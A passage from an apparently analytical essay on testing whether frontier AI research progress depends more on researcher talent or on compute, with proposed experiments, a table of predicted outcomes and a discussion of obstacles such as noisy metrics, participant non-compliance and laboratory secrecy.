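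The laboratory would also have to scale up methods that did badly in the small runs. Companies normally scale up only the methods that did well, so their records do not show how many good methods they discarded. Testing both groups is expensive. Ten training runs, each 1 per cent of the size of GPT-4.5's final run, would cost about $13 million in total, based on the low estimate of $130 million for that run. As Ho and Whitfill point out, a test at full frontier size needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

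A cheaper proposed test uses public history to see whether discoveries come mostly from the companies with the most chips or from the same researchers repeatedly. If talent is the main limit, researchers who move to a company with fewer chips should keep making discoveries there. The test requires people who moved for reasons unrelated to computing power, since many good researchers change jobs to get more of it.

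The table lists the predictions. The numerical ones use σ = 1 and a compute weight of 0.2 for the talent-dominated regime and 0.8 for the compute-dominated one.

| Observation | If talent dominates | If compute dominates | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress of teams with four times the chip quota of others | 1.3 times as much | 3 times as much | Teams leave chips idle or share their findings |
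| Pace after a new cluster doubles experiment compute | 1.15 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast | A backlog of good ideas, or new staff |
| Progress of agents with four times the working time on the same chips | 3 times as much | 1.3 times as much | Agents lose track in long sessions |
| Success of skipped ideas, tested at random | Almost all fail | Nearly as many work as among the chosen ideas | Researchers chose badly the first time |
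| Ranking of methods in small and large runs | Mostly the same | Often different | Settings suit only one size of model |
| Time logs | Chips wait for code and analysis | Finished code waits for chips | Long runs look like a shortage of chips |
| Where discoveries come from | The same people, wherever they work | The companies with the most chips | Rich companies hire the best people |

### Obstacles to a clear result

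Participants may not follow the experiment's design. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a trial that randomly assigned whether software developers could use AI on each task. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, and lower pay probably deterred others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated how much AI helped. Researchers with a small compute quota could similarly postpone the ideas that need the most compute until their quota rose, so a laboratory should fix the list of projects before it assigns the chips.

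Measuring progress is also difficult because different metrics can give very different rates of improvement for the same runs. In TasteVal, the compute advantage of the best models doubled every 3 months after December 2025, but the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Random variation can also look like progress. In METR's experiments on the NanoGPT speedrun, two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make training faster, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs.

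The value of an idea may also become clear only in a frontier training run, after the trial has ended. A three-month trial would have to rely on small tests, whose reliability is part of the dispute. Teams would also have little time to adapt to their new mix of people and chips, so the two inputs could look harder to substitute for each other than they are.

If teams share what they learn, the differences between them shrink. Suppose teams with extra compute make 3 units of progress and the others make 1, and each side can use half of what the other finds. The first group ends up with 3.5 units and the second with 2.5, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.4. A compute-dominated laboratory would then look talent-dominated. Keeping the teams apart would solve this, but the company would lose the benefit of their shared discoveries for months. Ideas also arrive from outside. Ho and Whitfill give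 the example of residual connections, a component of the Transformer that came largely from computer vision research.

Trials small enough for outsiders to run may not represent frontier research. Each attempt by a human expert in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, of which at most $100 was for the chip, whereas frontier laboratories spend several times as much on compute as on staff. The tasks may also be unrepresentative because they had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the compute advantage of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

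Frontier laboratories could run more realistic trials, but they publish little about their research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI systems that do research. They ask companies to publish this figure, along with spending on experiments over time and staff numbers by role and seniority. A company could also publish the gains from a two-by-two trial without describing the methods its teams found. But competitors could use even those numbers to decide whether to spend their next billion dollars on researchers or chips, so the company has a reason to keep them private.
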